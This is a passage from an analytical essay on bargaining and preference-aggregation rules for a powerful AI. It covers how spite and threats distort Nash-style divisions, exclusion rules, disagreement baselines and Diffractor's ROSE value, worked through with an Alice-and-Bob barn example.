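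With the lottery, the majority backs down at once. Suppose it values a peaceful future at 1, a future in which it hurts the minority at 1.01, and the future that the minority would vote for in response at 0. Trying to hurt the minority is then worth only 0.51 × 1.01, or about 0.52, compared with 1 for leaving it in peace. The 49% are safe because the majority fears what they might vote for, but the same fear gives the 1% of fanatics their power, so one can't simply remove the lottery's reward for the fanatics and keep its protection for the 49%.

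One could try to separate the two in other ways. Cederborg proposes disregarding preferences about a person unless they show concern for her well-being or she approves of counting them. Negotiations could also start from a baseline other than the lottery.

Dividing the resources instead of voting on a single future may not solve the problem either, because the spiteful minority could use its share to hurt the others. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss a similar approach to charity, where donors split their money among causes in proportion to their confidence in the theories behind them. Applied to people, this would give the spiteful 1% only 1% of the resources. But if a given amount of resources can do 100 times as much harm as good, their 1% could do damage worth −1, against the 0.99 that the others get from the rest. The total is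 −0.01 again, and this time the harm would really happen.

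## Leaving harmful preferences out of the count

Bob's spite raises his share because the rule counts it. The obvious remedy is an exclusion rule, which drops some preferences before combining the rest. Most defenders of such rules have supported them on moral grounds, because they think nobody should have to help Bob enjoy Alice's losses. But even if a rule ignores his spite, Bob may still be able to gain from it, depending on which preferences the rule drops and where his leverage comes from.

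### Which preferences to drop

In an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) included in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Harsanyi excludes "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the total that a utilitarian should maximise. He argues that our duties to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards Bob can't oblige anyone to help him hurt Alice out of malice. Bob remains a member of the moral community, and his wish for a new roof counts as much as hers, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded.

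The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude much more. As Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Dworkin would count only personal preferences, which are about one's own goods and opportunities, and exclude external preferences, which are about what other people get. If a white applicant wants a law school to exclude black applicants, his preference is personal if he wants to improve his own chances and external if he despises them. He argues that if external preferences count, a person's prospects depend not only on what other people want for themselves but also on how much they like or respect him.

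Dworkin's rule therefore excludes affection as well as hatred. Suppose Bob has no spite, but Alice is fond of him and cares half as much about his satisfaction as about her own. With logarithmic utilities, the total is ln *x* + 1.5 × ln *y*, which is highest when she gets 40 units and he gets 60. Even allowing for her pleasure in his gain, she would prefer 50 each, which is the split under Dworkin's rule. Harsanyi's essay counts altruistic preferences, but Chang notes that Harsanyi later endorsed Dworkin's position.

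Robert Goodin, a political theorist, compares two kinds of filter in *Laundering preferences* (1995). An output filter, such as a right or a law against burning barns, removes certain options whatever people want. An input filter, such as setting Bob's *s* to zero, keeps certain preferences out of the calculation. Goodin thinks output filters are not enough, because weighing a humiliating wish shows disrespect to the person it targets, even if the state never acts on it.

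Goodin also tries to justify the filter by the preferences of the person it overrules. He argues that a sadist enjoys kicking a man more than kicking a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity, so the sadist has a reason to want public policy to keep recognising it. He also suggests that people might agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if others do the same. But Bob may not care about Alice's dignity at all and may simply want her to have fewer units. Bob also has little reason to agree to mutual restraint if nobody resents him. Goodin accepts that people would not filter out some of their own preferences, such as "principled malevolence", and would leave policy-makers to do it.

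*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, repeats three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*: a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it should start out uncertain what they are, and it should learn about them from human behaviour. Taken literally, the first principle would have the machine serve people's spite along with their other wishes. The book therefore proposes giving no weight to the pleasure people take in others' suffering.

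In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes a rule that counts a preference about a person only if it shows concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of counting it. Cederborg doesn't claim that the excluded preferences are objectively bad, and accepts that someone who hates all humans would have no reason to support the rule. Cederborg addresses the argument to everyone else, who would otherwise have no real influence over which preferences about them a powerful AI adopts.

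| Version | Bob's spite towards Alice | Alice's fondness for Bob | Bob's sincere belief that Alice deserves to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi's essay | Excluded | Counted | Excluded as a moral preference |
| Dworkin | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Russell | Excluded | Counted | Counted, unless it is only pleasure in her suffering |
| Cederborg | Excluded unless she approves | Counted | Excluded unless she approves |

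### What exclusion does for Alice

All four versions set *s* to zero in the score when Bob is simply spiteful. The sum with logarithms becomes ln *x* + ln *y* and the Nash product becomes *x* × *y*, so Alice and Bob each get 50 units under either rule, whether Bob's real spite weight is 0, 0.5 or 5. If the decision is binding, Bob gains nothing by becoming spiteful, pretending to be, or hiring a spiteful agent.

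Discounting his spite would not be enough. If spite counted at half strength, it would take twenty people with a spite weight of 0.1, instead of ten, to reduce Alice's weight in the sum to zero. Chang similarly argues that with a majority of Nazis, any discount short of full exclusion only changes how large the majority has to be.

Under the rescaled sum, a spiteful Bob should welcome the filter, at least if he cares about units. In the example with Carol, his spite left him and Alice with about 10 fewer units each. Those units went to Carol only because no one resented her, and the filter returns them to Bob and Alice.

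A filter is less effective when the parties can refuse the result, because Bob still has his spiteful preferences even if an arbitrator ignores them. With a spite weight of 1, he will barely accept 50 units. With a weight of 2, he will refuse anything below 67, so an offer of 50 leaves both parties with nothing. The arbitrator then has to choose between letting the deal fail and giving Bob more, which would reward his spite.

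The filter can prevent a deal the parties would otherwise have reached. If Alice's spite weight is 2 and Bob's is 0.5, the only division both will accept is 67 for her and 33 for him. With the filter, the recommended division is 50 each, which Alice rejects.

Excluding spite also does nothing about a threat that rests on real power. If Bob has no spite but has bound himself to burn the barn if talks fail, he gets 75 units because of that fallback, and the rule has no spite to exclude. If he has a spite weight of 0.2 and really would burn the barn after failed talks, Alice gets 11 units under the ordinary Nash solution. Excluding his spite from the score raises her share to 25, because Bob no longer gets credit for disliking her share or enjoying the fire. To bring her back to 50, the rule would also have to disregard the fire when setting the disagreement point.

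In the parliament of delegates, by contrast, excluding harmful preferences removes the whole threat. The fanatics cannot punish the heretics themselves, and the heretics fear them only because the AI might carry out their wishes. If the AI ignores those wishes, Cederborg argues, the heretics' delegates no longer have any reason to vote for the lesser punishment. So the filter works best where people can harm others only through the institution that applies it.

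### Spite in respectable clothes

Once spite no longer gets him a better deal, a spiteful Bob has a reason to hide it. He might say that Alice cheated his grandfather and that justice requires her to lose the barn. If the filter excludes only pleasure in suffering, it may let this claim through. Such claims can also be sincere. The fanatics in the parliament believe that heretics deserve punishment, and they might take no pleasure in it.

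Religion raises the same difficulty. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell says that if someone's deeply held belief requires killing you for no other good reason, your right to life always takes priority, and that this limits how much weight such beliefs can have. This seems right, but it only rules out killing. It leaves open how much the belief should count when it requires something milder, such as a smaller share for unbelievers.

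One could widen the definition of spite. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* counts vengefulness and spite towards particular groups, and *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* defines sadism as a direct preference for more suffering, even one that arises only in some contexts. Either definition would probably cover Bob's family grudge if he wanted Alice to suffer for its own sake. But a wide definition may also cover a victim's wish to see her attacker punished, which many people regard as legitimate.

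Deterrence is harder still to assess, because it is sometimes a good reason to punish. If Bob wants to punish Alice only so that others won't cheat him, he isn't spiteful. He should lose interest if he learns that nobody will hear about the punishment, or that a milder measure would deter people just as well. But he has an incentive to say that people will hear about it and that nothing milder would work.

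People can also disguise spite as kindness to somebody else. Suppose ten people resent Alice but know that the rule will ignore their resentment. Each could instead claim to care about Bob, with a weight of 0.1. The total becomes ln *x* + 2 × ln *y*, and Alice's share falls from 50 units to 33. Open spite would do more harm if it counted, since it would leave her with nothing. But Harsanyi's original version and Cederborg's both allow the disguised kind. Dworkin's excludes it, but it also ignores real affection.

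A machine that learned people's preferences from their behaviour would have trouble detecting any of these disguises. A selfish Bob and a spiteful Bob would make the same choices about how to divide the 100 units, and either could game a test that affected his share.

### What a preference is about

Bob might also have a preference that harms Alice but doesn't mention her. Suppose he says he wants an unbroken view of the hills, and her barn is in the way. If a preference is about Alice only when it refers to her, this one counts, and he can get the barn removed without showing any ill will.

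Judging what a preference is about by its effects instead would exclude far too much. Every unit that Bob gets is a unit that Alice doesn't, so his wish for his own share would be "about" her. She could refuse to let it count and take all 100 units. But her wish for a share would also be about him, and if both refused, no preferences would be left to count. Goodin finds a similar problem in attempts to protect purely private actions. No action is literally private, since every action affects somebody. If "private" instead means whatever people have a right to do, calling an action private can't explain why they have that right.

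Dworkin's distinction doesn't settle the matter either. Chang points out that Dworkin never says what counts as a "good". If satisfying an external preference is a good, Bob can redescribe his spite as a personal preference for feeling satisfied. Chang suggests that Dworkin may have meant only sensory or physical experiences, but Bob's irritation when he sees Alice's barn is an experience too.

Chang would count some preferences that grow out of moral disapproval, such as a wish not to come across pornography in public, as long as they concern the person's own life and not how others live. This is sensible, but a man who hates his neighbour will often genuinely wish not to see her, and that wish also concerns his own life.

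It may be more useful to ask what Bob would accept instead. Somebody could offer to move the barn, at no cost to Alice, to a place where he can't see it. If he refuses, he probably didn't care about the view. If he accepts only to hide his spite, Alice still has her barn. The test therefore works fairly well even when he knows about it, unlike asking him about his motives. But it requires a harmless substitute, and some projects, such as the art form that requires vast numbers of suffering minds, have none.

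Cederborg says that almost any common-sense reading of the rule would protect the heretics. That is plausible when a fanatic wants to punish particular people, but the rule may not protect the new minds that the AI torments in the lesser punishment. It protects each individual in the group whose preferences the AI consults, and the new minds don't belong to that group. A fanatic could want more suffering minds to exist without wanting anyone in particular to suffer. Excluding preferences for suffering, regardless of who suffers, would cover this case, so the two approaches might work better together.

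Cederborg's second condition, approval, also needs protection from threats. If Alice can give her approval during negotiations, Bob can threaten to burn her barn unless she lets his spite count. The condition is safer if it depends on what she would freely approve, but then somebody has to judge that for her.

None of the obvious judges is satisfactory. Bob will say that his wishes have nothing to do with Alice, and she may say that they all do. If her complaints persuade an official, she gains as well. Suppose he decides that half of Bob's interest in the good is really a wish to keep it from her, and halves Bob's weight accordingly. The sum becomes ln *x* + 0.5 × ln *y*, which gives Alice 67 units and Bob 33. A successful false accusation would then gain her exactly what a spite weight of 0.5 gained Bob when spite counted. (The Nash solution would ignore this change of scale.)

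Harsanyi's list makes such accusations easier because it includes envy. If Bob had 20 units and Alice had 80, she could dismiss his complaint as envious, although he might be asking only for equal treatment. Harsanyi knew he lacked a precise criterion. In a note to his essay, he mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that we need to respect only legitimate interests but never clearly defined which interests are legitimate. Harsanyi adds that a satisfactory theory of the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major step forward.

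### The case for counting everything

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart thought that no pleasure is bad in itself, not even a sadist's. On his view, we dislike sadism because in our world sadists do harm, and a utilitarian already counts that harm. Also excluding the pleasure from the count would treat some people's satisfactions as worthless because we dislike their source.

Critics of Dworkin make a related complaint about equality. He called including external preferences "double counting". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving them out undercounts the people who hold them, and C. Edwin Baker called it "half counting". Chang, who favours exclusion, agrees that Dworkin's use of the phrase assumes what he should prove, because whether Bob's spite is an extra vote or part of his one vote depends on whether it should count.

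Incentives give a better reason to treat spite differently. If spite counts, Bob can lower Alice's share merely by changing how he feels about her. He can't do this if only his wishes for himself count. Hart's objection shows that ignoring spite leaves spiteful people worse off, but not that they should be able to shift the loss to Alice.

R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by saying that the troubling cases are unrealistic. He thought no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews so intensely that satisfying him would outweigh their suffering. Chang replies that no one's hatred needs to be unusually intense, because at any intensity, enough haters per victim would outweigh the suffering. He also considers more ordinary cases, such as racial segregation or immigration restrictions, where the arguments on both sides are close and a little prejudice could decide the matter.

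Hare also suggested that institutions should encourage people to give up harmful pleasures. So a utilitarian who thinks that every pleasure counts could still support leaving harmful preferences out because of the effects of doing so. Harsanyi's essay provides the basis for such an argument, although he doesn't apply it to spite. He says that we should judge a moral rule by what would happen if everybody knew about it. If everybody knew that people were allowed to break promises whenever this did slightly more good than keeping them, promises would be worth much less. Likewise, if everybody knew that spite earned a larger share, people would be more spiteful, or pretend to be.

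The economist James Mirrlees suggested a narrower filter, which Sen and Williams discuss. He would ignore some effects on a person who "could just decide not to be unhappy" about what somebody else does. This fits the incentive problem well, because it would exclude spite that Bob had adopted for gain and could drop, though not a hatred he couldn't help.

Dworkin (1981), in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, distinguishes the argument that censorship would make the community worse off in the long run from the argument that it violates individual rights even if the community would benefit. Arguments for excluding spite divide in the same way. The incentive argument is of the first kind, so it is weak where Bob can't control his feelings, can't fake them, and doesn't know how the rule works. Someone who wants to ignore his spite even in that case also needs a moral argument.

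Leaving spite out of the count is hardest when it is part of a moral view. Many thoughtful people believe that murderers deserve to suffer, whether or not this deters anyone. Dworkin answers that a utilitarian can't be neutral about a theory that contradicts utilitarianism. If everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, then the Nazi theory that Jews' preferences deserve less is false, and officials should oppose it.

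Chang finds this too strong, because it would exclude every rival political theory, including egalitarian ones such as John Rawls's. A utilitarian can also think a view false and still give weight to the preferences of people who hold it, without contradiction. But Chang thinks giving them weight would be awkward, because the utilitarian would have to sacrifice some people's interests to views he considered mistaken, simply because they were popular.

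Dworkin's rule also excludes too much when it comes to people's own conduct. If environmentalists enjoy recycling because of their moral convictions, the rule would ignore that enjoyment, and a planner would have a reason to make them recycle less. Chang would therefore count people's moral views about how to run their own lives, but not about how others should run theirs. Cederborg's rule also avoids the problem, since a wish to recycle isn't about anyone else.

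Both proposals would still allow imprisonment, because the public's wish to be safe from a murderer is a wish about its own safety, even if satisfying it means locking him up. Exclusion removes only the demand for punishment that protects nobody. A convinced retributivist will still object, and the incentive argument won't persuade him unless he accepts that other people could profit by pretending to share his view.

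Another objection draws on an argument by the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell that any rule based on more than people's utilities must sometimes choose an outcome that everybody likes less. Exclusion does this if Alice and Bob both have a spite weight of 2. Each then has a utility of −50 from an even split and 0 if both get nothing, so they would both rather see the 100 units destroyed. The filter still recommends 50 each.

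Chang answers that a theory of fairness can give priority to unanimous preferences and apply its other principles only when people disagree. Alice and Bob could then have the units destroyed. Cederborg's rule allows the same result, since each would approve of counting the other's spite if the other did the same. Because this exception requires unanimity, it doesn't help a spiteful Bob against an unwilling Alice.

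The most practical worry is that whoever controls the filter will abuse it. Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objects that another of Harsanyi's filters, which disregards choices made rashly or in strong excitement, is inconsistent with the rest of the theory and potentially hostile to liberty. A filter that excludes malice could be at least as dangerous, because governments often accuse their critics of hating the nation or some group within it.

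Democratic control may not help if the majority is spiteful. Dworkin thought that legislators who ignored their constituents' external preferences would lose their seats, and that votes don't reveal which preferences lie behind them. He therefore relied on rights to rule out the decisions most likely to reflect prejudice. Goodin suggests a modest input filter that forbids legislators to voice degrading preferences in debate but leaves them free to vote as their constituents wish. He admits that this would be little more than a polite fiction, though he values it as a sign of respect. The filter wouldn't change incentives, because spite would still win votes.

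The sizes of the possible errors are a reason to be slow to accuse any one person of spite. If the rule mistakenly counts a spite weight of 0.1, Alice loses fewer than 3 units under the sum with logarithms. If it mistakenly halves the weight of Bob's honest wishes, he loses 17. But mild spite adds up, so a filter that lets it through in individuals still needs a way to detect when a whole village shares it.

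## Choosing a baseline that threats cannot move

Bob still has the power to burn Alice's barn even if an exclusion rule leaves his spite out of the calculation. That power affects the division through the disagreement point, so the obvious remedy is to choose a different disagreement point. A candidate fails if Bob could get more by becoming more harmful or more spiteful.

A baseline that fails the test is wasteful as well as unfair. A binding threat to burn the barn raised Bob's share from 50 units to 75, so he would spend up to 25 units on the means to make it. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) model this kind of spending. The parties make irreversible investments in "guns", which improve their threat payoffs but leave less to share, so bargaining solutions can be ranked by their efficiency. The parties have no reason to buy guns for bargaining if guns can't move the baseline.

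Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that when the bargainers are moral theories, we need only choose a disagreement point that makes the whole bargaining theory give satisfactory results. An arbitrator between Alice and Bob has some of the same freedom, although Alice and Bob, unlike moral theories, can walk away.

### What the parties already have

The simplest baseline is the status quo, in which Alice has her barn, Bob has nothing, and neither has any of the 100 units. A threat to burn the barn tomorrow doesn't change what she has today, so a selfish Bob gets 50 units no matter how much damage he could do.

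If the baseline is how things stand when the talks open, Bob can still gain by starting harm beforehand that a deal can undo. Suppose he padlocks the barn, and Alice would lose 60 units and Bob 10 if it stayed locked. The baseline is then −60 for Alice and −10 for Bob, the same as with a binding threat to burn the barn, and Bob again ends up with 75 units once they agree to remove the lock. Burning the barn in advance would instead leave him 10 units worse off, because no agreement could bring it back and they would have only the 100 units to share.

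Setting the baseline at an earlier date would leave out the padlock. But if people know the date in advance, they can do their harm before it, and if it is far in the past, someone has to decide which old wrongs to reverse.

The status quo does nothing about spite. With a spite weight of 1, Bob still gets 75 units.

It also favours anyone who is content with things as they are. In one model of a moral parliament that used Nash bargaining, the results were very sensitive to the default. When the default was for each worldview to spend its own share of a budget, no compromise could improve on it for everyone. When the default was a neutral zero, bargaining produced compromises, but many of the worldviews would have preferred to spend their own share.

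Stuart Armstrong, who writes about AI safety, proposed a rule that uses the default differently. It sets each party's utility at 0 for the default and 1 for the best outcome that party could get, then picks the outcome with the highest total. Suppose Alice owns 51 units, Bob owns 49, and both value units equally. Alice could gain at most 49 units and Bob 51, so a unit counts for 1/49 if she gets it and 1/51 if he does. The rule therefore gives her everything. But if Bob first destroys three of her units, she has fewer than he does and the rule gives him everything. Alice should also turn down a windfall that would bring her one unit and Bob five, because it would leave him with more than her.

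Armstrong accepted that the rule goes to extremes in such cases, as any rule that maximises a total can. He argued that someone who knows nothing about their future partners should expect to gain more from lopsided deals than they lose. This defence doesn't cover a partner who has arranged the default to his advantage. Armstrong also described a version limited to deals that leave everyone better off than the default, which would at least stop Bob from taking what Alice owns.

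Neither version passes the test for spite. If both parties start with nothing and their utilities are square roots, each one's best outcome is 10 above the default, so rescaling doesn't change their relative weights. At a spite weight of 0.5, Alice gets 20 units, the same as under the plain sum. Rescaling protected her earlier only because it started from each party's *worst* outcome, which was far below zero for a spiteful Bob.

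### Gauthier's proviso

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from what self-interested people would agree to. His bargainers know who they are and what they own, but they may not bargain with anything they gained by preying on each other. He also rejects using the "threat point", where each side does its worst to the other, as the baseline. The baseline must instead satisfy what he calls the Lockean proviso, under which nobody may worsen another's situation except where necessary to avoid worsening their own. He measures worsening roughly against how each person would have fared if they had never interacted.

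This baseline deals with the padlock as well as the matches. Without Bob, Alice's barn would be open, so her fallback includes an open barn. The baseline doesn't require choosing a date, but somebody has to work out how people would have fared without each other. That is easy for a padlock and much harder for two families who have traded, quarrelled and intermarried for a century.

Spite is a problem here because Gauthier measures worsening in utility. If Bob has a spite weight of 0.2, the mere existence of Alice's barn lowers his utility by 12 units compared with a world without her, while he would lose only 10 by burning it. Taken literally, the proviso seems to let him burn it to keep his own situation from getting worse. A selfish Bob could not justify burning it this way. Measuring worsening in resources would remove this justification, but a spiteful Bob would still get more than half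 of the 100 units, as he does under the status quo.

It is also unclear why Bob should respect the proviso. Gauthier answers that discerning people won't cooperate with someone who violates it. This gives Bob a reason to respect it only if he gains from Alice's cooperation, as he does when he needs her consent to get any of the 100 units. The proviso therefore gives the least protection to people who have little to offer others.

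### Guaranteed minimums and worst outcomes

Another baseline is each party's guaranteed minimum, the most that it can secure whatever the other does. This baseline rewards Bob's ability to burn the barn even more than Nash's theory of threats does, although it sounds cautious and fair. Alice can't stop the fire, so her minimum is −60. Bob can always leave the barn alone, so his is 0. An agreement then gains them 160 units over their combined minimums. Each gets half of that gain, which leaves Alice with 20 and Bob with 80.

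Under Nash's theory, Bob got 75 because the 10 units he would lose by carrying out the threat counted against him. Here that loss doesn't count, because Alice's minimum is calculated as if he might burn the barn and his own as if he won't. In the feud, where she would lose 200 units and he would lose 140, her minimum is −200, so she ends up with −50. Bob gets the whole 100, and she has to pay him another 50 units.

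A guarantee can be useful without serving as the baseline. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* describes strategies for agents that are sufficiently transparent to each other. If all of them adopt these strategies, each gets at least as much as in the trade it likes least. In Alice's least favorite trade, Bob would take all 100 units and her barn would survive, so her worst result would be 0 instead of −60. This guarantee sets a minimum for Alice but doesn't determine how much more she should get.

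Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's worst-outcome baseline also rewards Bob for having matches. If a fire is one of the available outcomes, the worst outcome is −60 for Alice and −10 for a selfish Bob, so Bob gets 75 units without making a threat.

They suggest a variant that considers only efficient outcomes, those where no party can be made better off without making another worse off. A selfish Bob gains nothing from a fire, so it is not efficient, and each party's worst efficient outcome is to get none of the 100 units. Alice and Bob therefore split the units equally. A little spite doesn't change this, because it lowers Bob's worst outcome by just enough to cancel its effect on the product. But once his spite weight passes 1/6, his favourite outcome is to have all 100 units and burn the barn, so the fire now counts as efficient. Alice's worst efficient outcome falls to −60 and her share drops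 from 50 units to 20.

A numerical example from an online discussion of bargaining between worldviews shows how worst outcomes can distort a choice even without spite. One worldview cares about suffering everywhere, while the other cares mainly about its own surroundings. Compared with the status quo, option A is worth 2 to the first and 10 to the second, and option B is worth 4 and 6. The products are 20 and 24, so the Nash solution picks B. (It can't mix them in this example.) Now measure from the worst possible future, which the first worldview thinks 10,000 worse than the status quo and the second only 2 worse:

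| Baseline | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2 × 10 = 20 | 4 × 6 = 24 | B |
| Worst possible future | 10,002 × 12 = 120,024 | 10,004 × 8 = 80,032 | A |

Nobody's preferences between A and B have changed. But the Nash solution responds to proportional gains, and two extra units are a tiny proportional gain for a party already credited with 10,000 for avoiding disaster. The worldview that gives the worst future the lowest value therefore loses nearly all its influence over the choice between two good futures.

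A worst-outcome baseline can also bring back the lottery from the parliament of delegates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a version of the Nash solution that gives more probable theories more weight. They prove that when there are only two options, each favoured by one theory, this version gives each option a chance equal to the probability of the theory that favours it. If it were applied to people, with heaven and hell as the only options, the spiteful 1% would create a 1% chance of hell.

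### What each would really do

Diffractor's alternative to the CoCo value takes its baseline from what the parties would want to do if bargaining broke down. Each party's fallback must be its best response to the other's, chosen without regard to its effect on the bargain. A selfish Bob would leave the barn alone after a breakdown, so his threat does not change the baseline. The parties then split the gains from agreement equally.

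In a Nash equilibrium, each party's strategy is a best response to the other's. Diffractor prefers a looser condition called correlated equilibrium, which lets the parties coordinate on a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. Each party receives a recommended action, and none gains by deviating from it while the others follow theirs. Any random mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, and computers can find correlated equilibria in a reasonable time, whereas Nash equilibria can be very hard to compute.

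But there are usually many equilibria, and Diffractor has no principled way to choose one as the baseline. Suppose that in Chicken, a driver who goes straight gets 60 while the one who swerves gets 20. If both swerve, they get 50 each, and if they crash, they get nothing. It is an equilibrium for either driver to go straight while the other swerves. If the baseline is the equilibrium that favours Bob, he ends up with 70 and Alice with 30. If a coin toss decides who swerves in the baseline, they end up with 50 each. A reputation for recklessness might help Bob if it persuades whoever picks the baseline that Alice would swerve.

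With more than two parties, the rule must also specify what a group could achieve on its own, which depends on whether the outsiders would cooperate or fight among themselves. Diffractor presents the proposal as a direction to explore, not a solution.

A more basic weakness is that a party's best response depends on what that party wants. If Bob's spite weight is above 1/6, he would actually burn the barn, so the fire becomes the baseline. Bob gets 50 units if he is selfish, but 89 if his spite weight is 0.2.

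The commenter who defended the monotonicity axiom on Diffractor's post argues that this kind of baseline gives parties an extra incentive to change their preferences before they bargain. The commenter doesn't think this is a very strong argument, because the scheme gives people no reason to report their preferences honestly anyway. But the barn example suggests that the extra incentive can be large. Becoming spiteful gains Bob 39 units under the best-response rule, but only 14 under a rule that rewards binding threats, where a selfish Bob could already get 75.

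Bob may not need to become spiteful. If he can find someone to pay him 11 units in the event of a fire, burning the barn becomes his best response for purely financial reasons.

The same commenter suggests using what actually happens when talks break down as the baseline. Nobody sees that outcome when talks succeed, so the commenter proposes looking at cases where they fail. That would give Bob a reason to build a record of burning barns. He loses 10 units by burning one, but if arbitrators then expect him to burn the next, he gains 25 in every later deal.

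The table gives Alice's share of the 100 units when Bob can burn the barn but hasn't bound himself to do so.

| Baseline | Bob has no spite | Spite weight 0.1 | Spite weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo, with no harm begun | 50 | 45 | 42 |
| Gauthier's proviso, measured in resources | 50 | 45 | 42 |
| Guaranteed minimum | 20 | 15 | 11 |
| Worst efficient outcome | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Best response | 50 | 45 | 11 |

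No row stays at 50. To stay at 50, the rule would have to use one of the first two baselines and also exclude Bob's spite from the score. One could also repair the best-response rule by asking what Bob would do if he had no spite. With a weight of 0.2, he would still accept the resulting 50 units.

### A world without the AI

When people negotiate over what a powerful AI should do, another natural baseline is the world in which nobody builds it. In *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, davidad (2023) says plans for such an AI should come as close as possible to "fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". A Pareto improvement benefits somebody and makes nobody worse off. The list proposes a Nash bargaining solution with a random dictator as the baseline. After Cederborg objected that this would give power to fanatics, davidad explained that the dictator could choose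 only among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence.

Everyone effectively gets a veto. Any punishment would leave the heretics in the parliament of delegates worse off than if the AI had never existed, so they could block it. The fanatics then can't use the threat of punishment to bargain.

But the fanatics have vetoes too. In an example from the discussion of Cederborg's objection, nine heretics and one fanatic have one cake each, and an AI can produce twenty more. The fanatic gains 1 for every cake he gets and loses 1 for every cake a heretic gets. Giving him eleven of the new cakes and each heretic one is a Pareto improvement, since he gains 11 − 9 = 2. The commenter who gave the example wanted to show that a deal is possible, and conceded that this one isn't especially fair.

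The Nash solution would also pick this division. The fanatic will veto anything that gives him fewer than ten cakes, so he gets ten plus an equal share of the remaining ten. Without his spite, everyone would get two. If a second person felt as he does about everyone else, the only acceptable deal would give each of them ten cakes and the other eight people none, and if a third did too, no deal would be possible.

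Cederborg's own objection is that some people would accept no compensation. Gregg and Jeff both believe that an AI has a duty to punish heretics, and neither would tolerate an AI that fails to do so, whatever he got in return. They disagree about who is a heretic, and every person is a heretic to at least one of them, so anything that improves anyone's life is unacceptable to Gregg or to Jeff. A later version of the objection needs only one fanatic and one victim. The fanatic would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world, and he considers any AI that spares the victim unethical. Since the victim vetoes the punishment, no option satisfies both, and a cleverer AI would only confirm this.

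One participant in the discussion at first estimated about a 20% chance that such people would leave no acceptable option, partly because the fanatic might change his mind if he knew more. The participant later accepted the argument against davidad's baseline and proposed one in which somebody builds the AI and it then does nothing. The fanatic couldn't object to the AI's existence, because it would exist in the baseline too. Cederborg replied with a slightly different fanatic, who thinks an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything. He would tolerate an idle AI, but he considers any action by an AI that spares heretics worse than no action.

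These fanatics become more contrived with each repair, but the difficulty doesn't depend on them. People can hold incompatible and absolute views about power without hating anyone. As Cederborg points out, many people care a great deal about who is in charge. If one person rejects every future in which a certain party rules and another rejects every future in which it doesn't, no future can satisfy a unanimity rule.

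Economists rarely run into this problem when they call a policy a Pareto improvement. Cederborg imagines an economist whose policy would improve the lives of heretics, and who learns that some people want heretics to burn in hell. The economist would presumably say that economic policy isn't meant to satisfy such people, and can ignore them because they have no veto. A designer who keeps the unanimity requirement could also ignore certain objections, such as a complaint that somebody else is better off, but that is another exclusion rule with the same borderline cases. It might not even stop the fanatic, who can say that he objects to the AI's conduct and not to the victim's happiness.

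The no-AI baseline doesn't fully pass the test for harm either. If a world without the AI looks terrible, people will accept bad treatment to avoid it, so a party gains by making that world worse for others. Cederborg describes a negotiation between an altruist who cares about the average person and a man who wants half of humanity punished. They can agree only on plans that make life much better for one half and worse for the other. The worse off the average person would be without the AI, the more punishment the altruist should be willing to accept.

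Some parties may also have an alternative that this baseline leaves out. A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* notes that powerful groups, such as states with large militaries, have to find a proposal more appealing than acting without a deal. A state that could build the AI by itself would compare any agreement with a world run by its own AI.

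## Rules that pay nothing for the power to destroy

Each baseline so far let Bob gain from spite, harm, or both. In 2022 Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, a division in which a person gains nothing from being able to destroy another's utility at no loss to themselves. Like the CoCo value, it assumes transferable utility.

### When only one party can act

Suppose Bob owns a field next to Alice's beehives. If he plants wheat, he earns 50 and she earns nothing. If he plants clover, he earns 30 and she earns 40. Clover earns them more in total, so Alice has a reason to pay him to plant it. The ROSE value gives Bob 50, the most he could earn without any payment, and gives Alice the rest of the joint maximum of 70. She therefore pays him 20 (plus a cent, so that he prefers clover).

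Splitting the gains evenly can make a tiny change in Bob's feelings worth 30 units to him, though it may seem fairer in the clover case, where it would divide the 20 units that clover adds and give Bob 60 and Alice 10. Suppose Bob has a button that would leave Alice 60 units worse off, and pressing it is worth *g* units to him. If *g* is slightly below zero, he would not press it after a breakdown, so an even split of the gains gives him nothing. If *g* is slightly above zero, he would press it, so Alice's fallback is −60 and an even split gives him about 30.

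Under the ROSE value, Bob gets *g* if it is positive and nothing otherwise, so a small change in his feelings changes what he gets only slightly. Diffractor thinks this is right, because a small payment could cancel out a small change in what Bob wants.

### Five conditions and a proof

When Bob can act and Alice can only pay, the ROSE value is the only division that meets five conditions:

- Each party gets at least what it could secure on its own.
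- The two payoffs add up to the joint maximum.
- A new option that only duplicates or mixes existing ones changes nothing.
- Losing an option never makes Bob better off.
- Giving Bob a costless way to destroy utility changes nothing.

The second, third and fourth are also among the axioms behind the CoCo value, though the CoCo version of the fourth protects both parties. The last axiom rules out the CoCo value.

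The proof turns a simpler game into the real one. In the button example with *g* = 6, the ROSE value is −6 for Alice and 6 for Bob.

1. Suppose Bob's only options are to do nothing or to take a settlement that gives Alice −6 and him 6. She can't end up below −6, he can secure 6, and no outcome has a total above zero. They must therefore get exactly −6 and 6.
2. Let Bob also destroy as much of either party's utility as he likes, at no cost, alongside either option. By the fifth condition, the payoffs stay the same.
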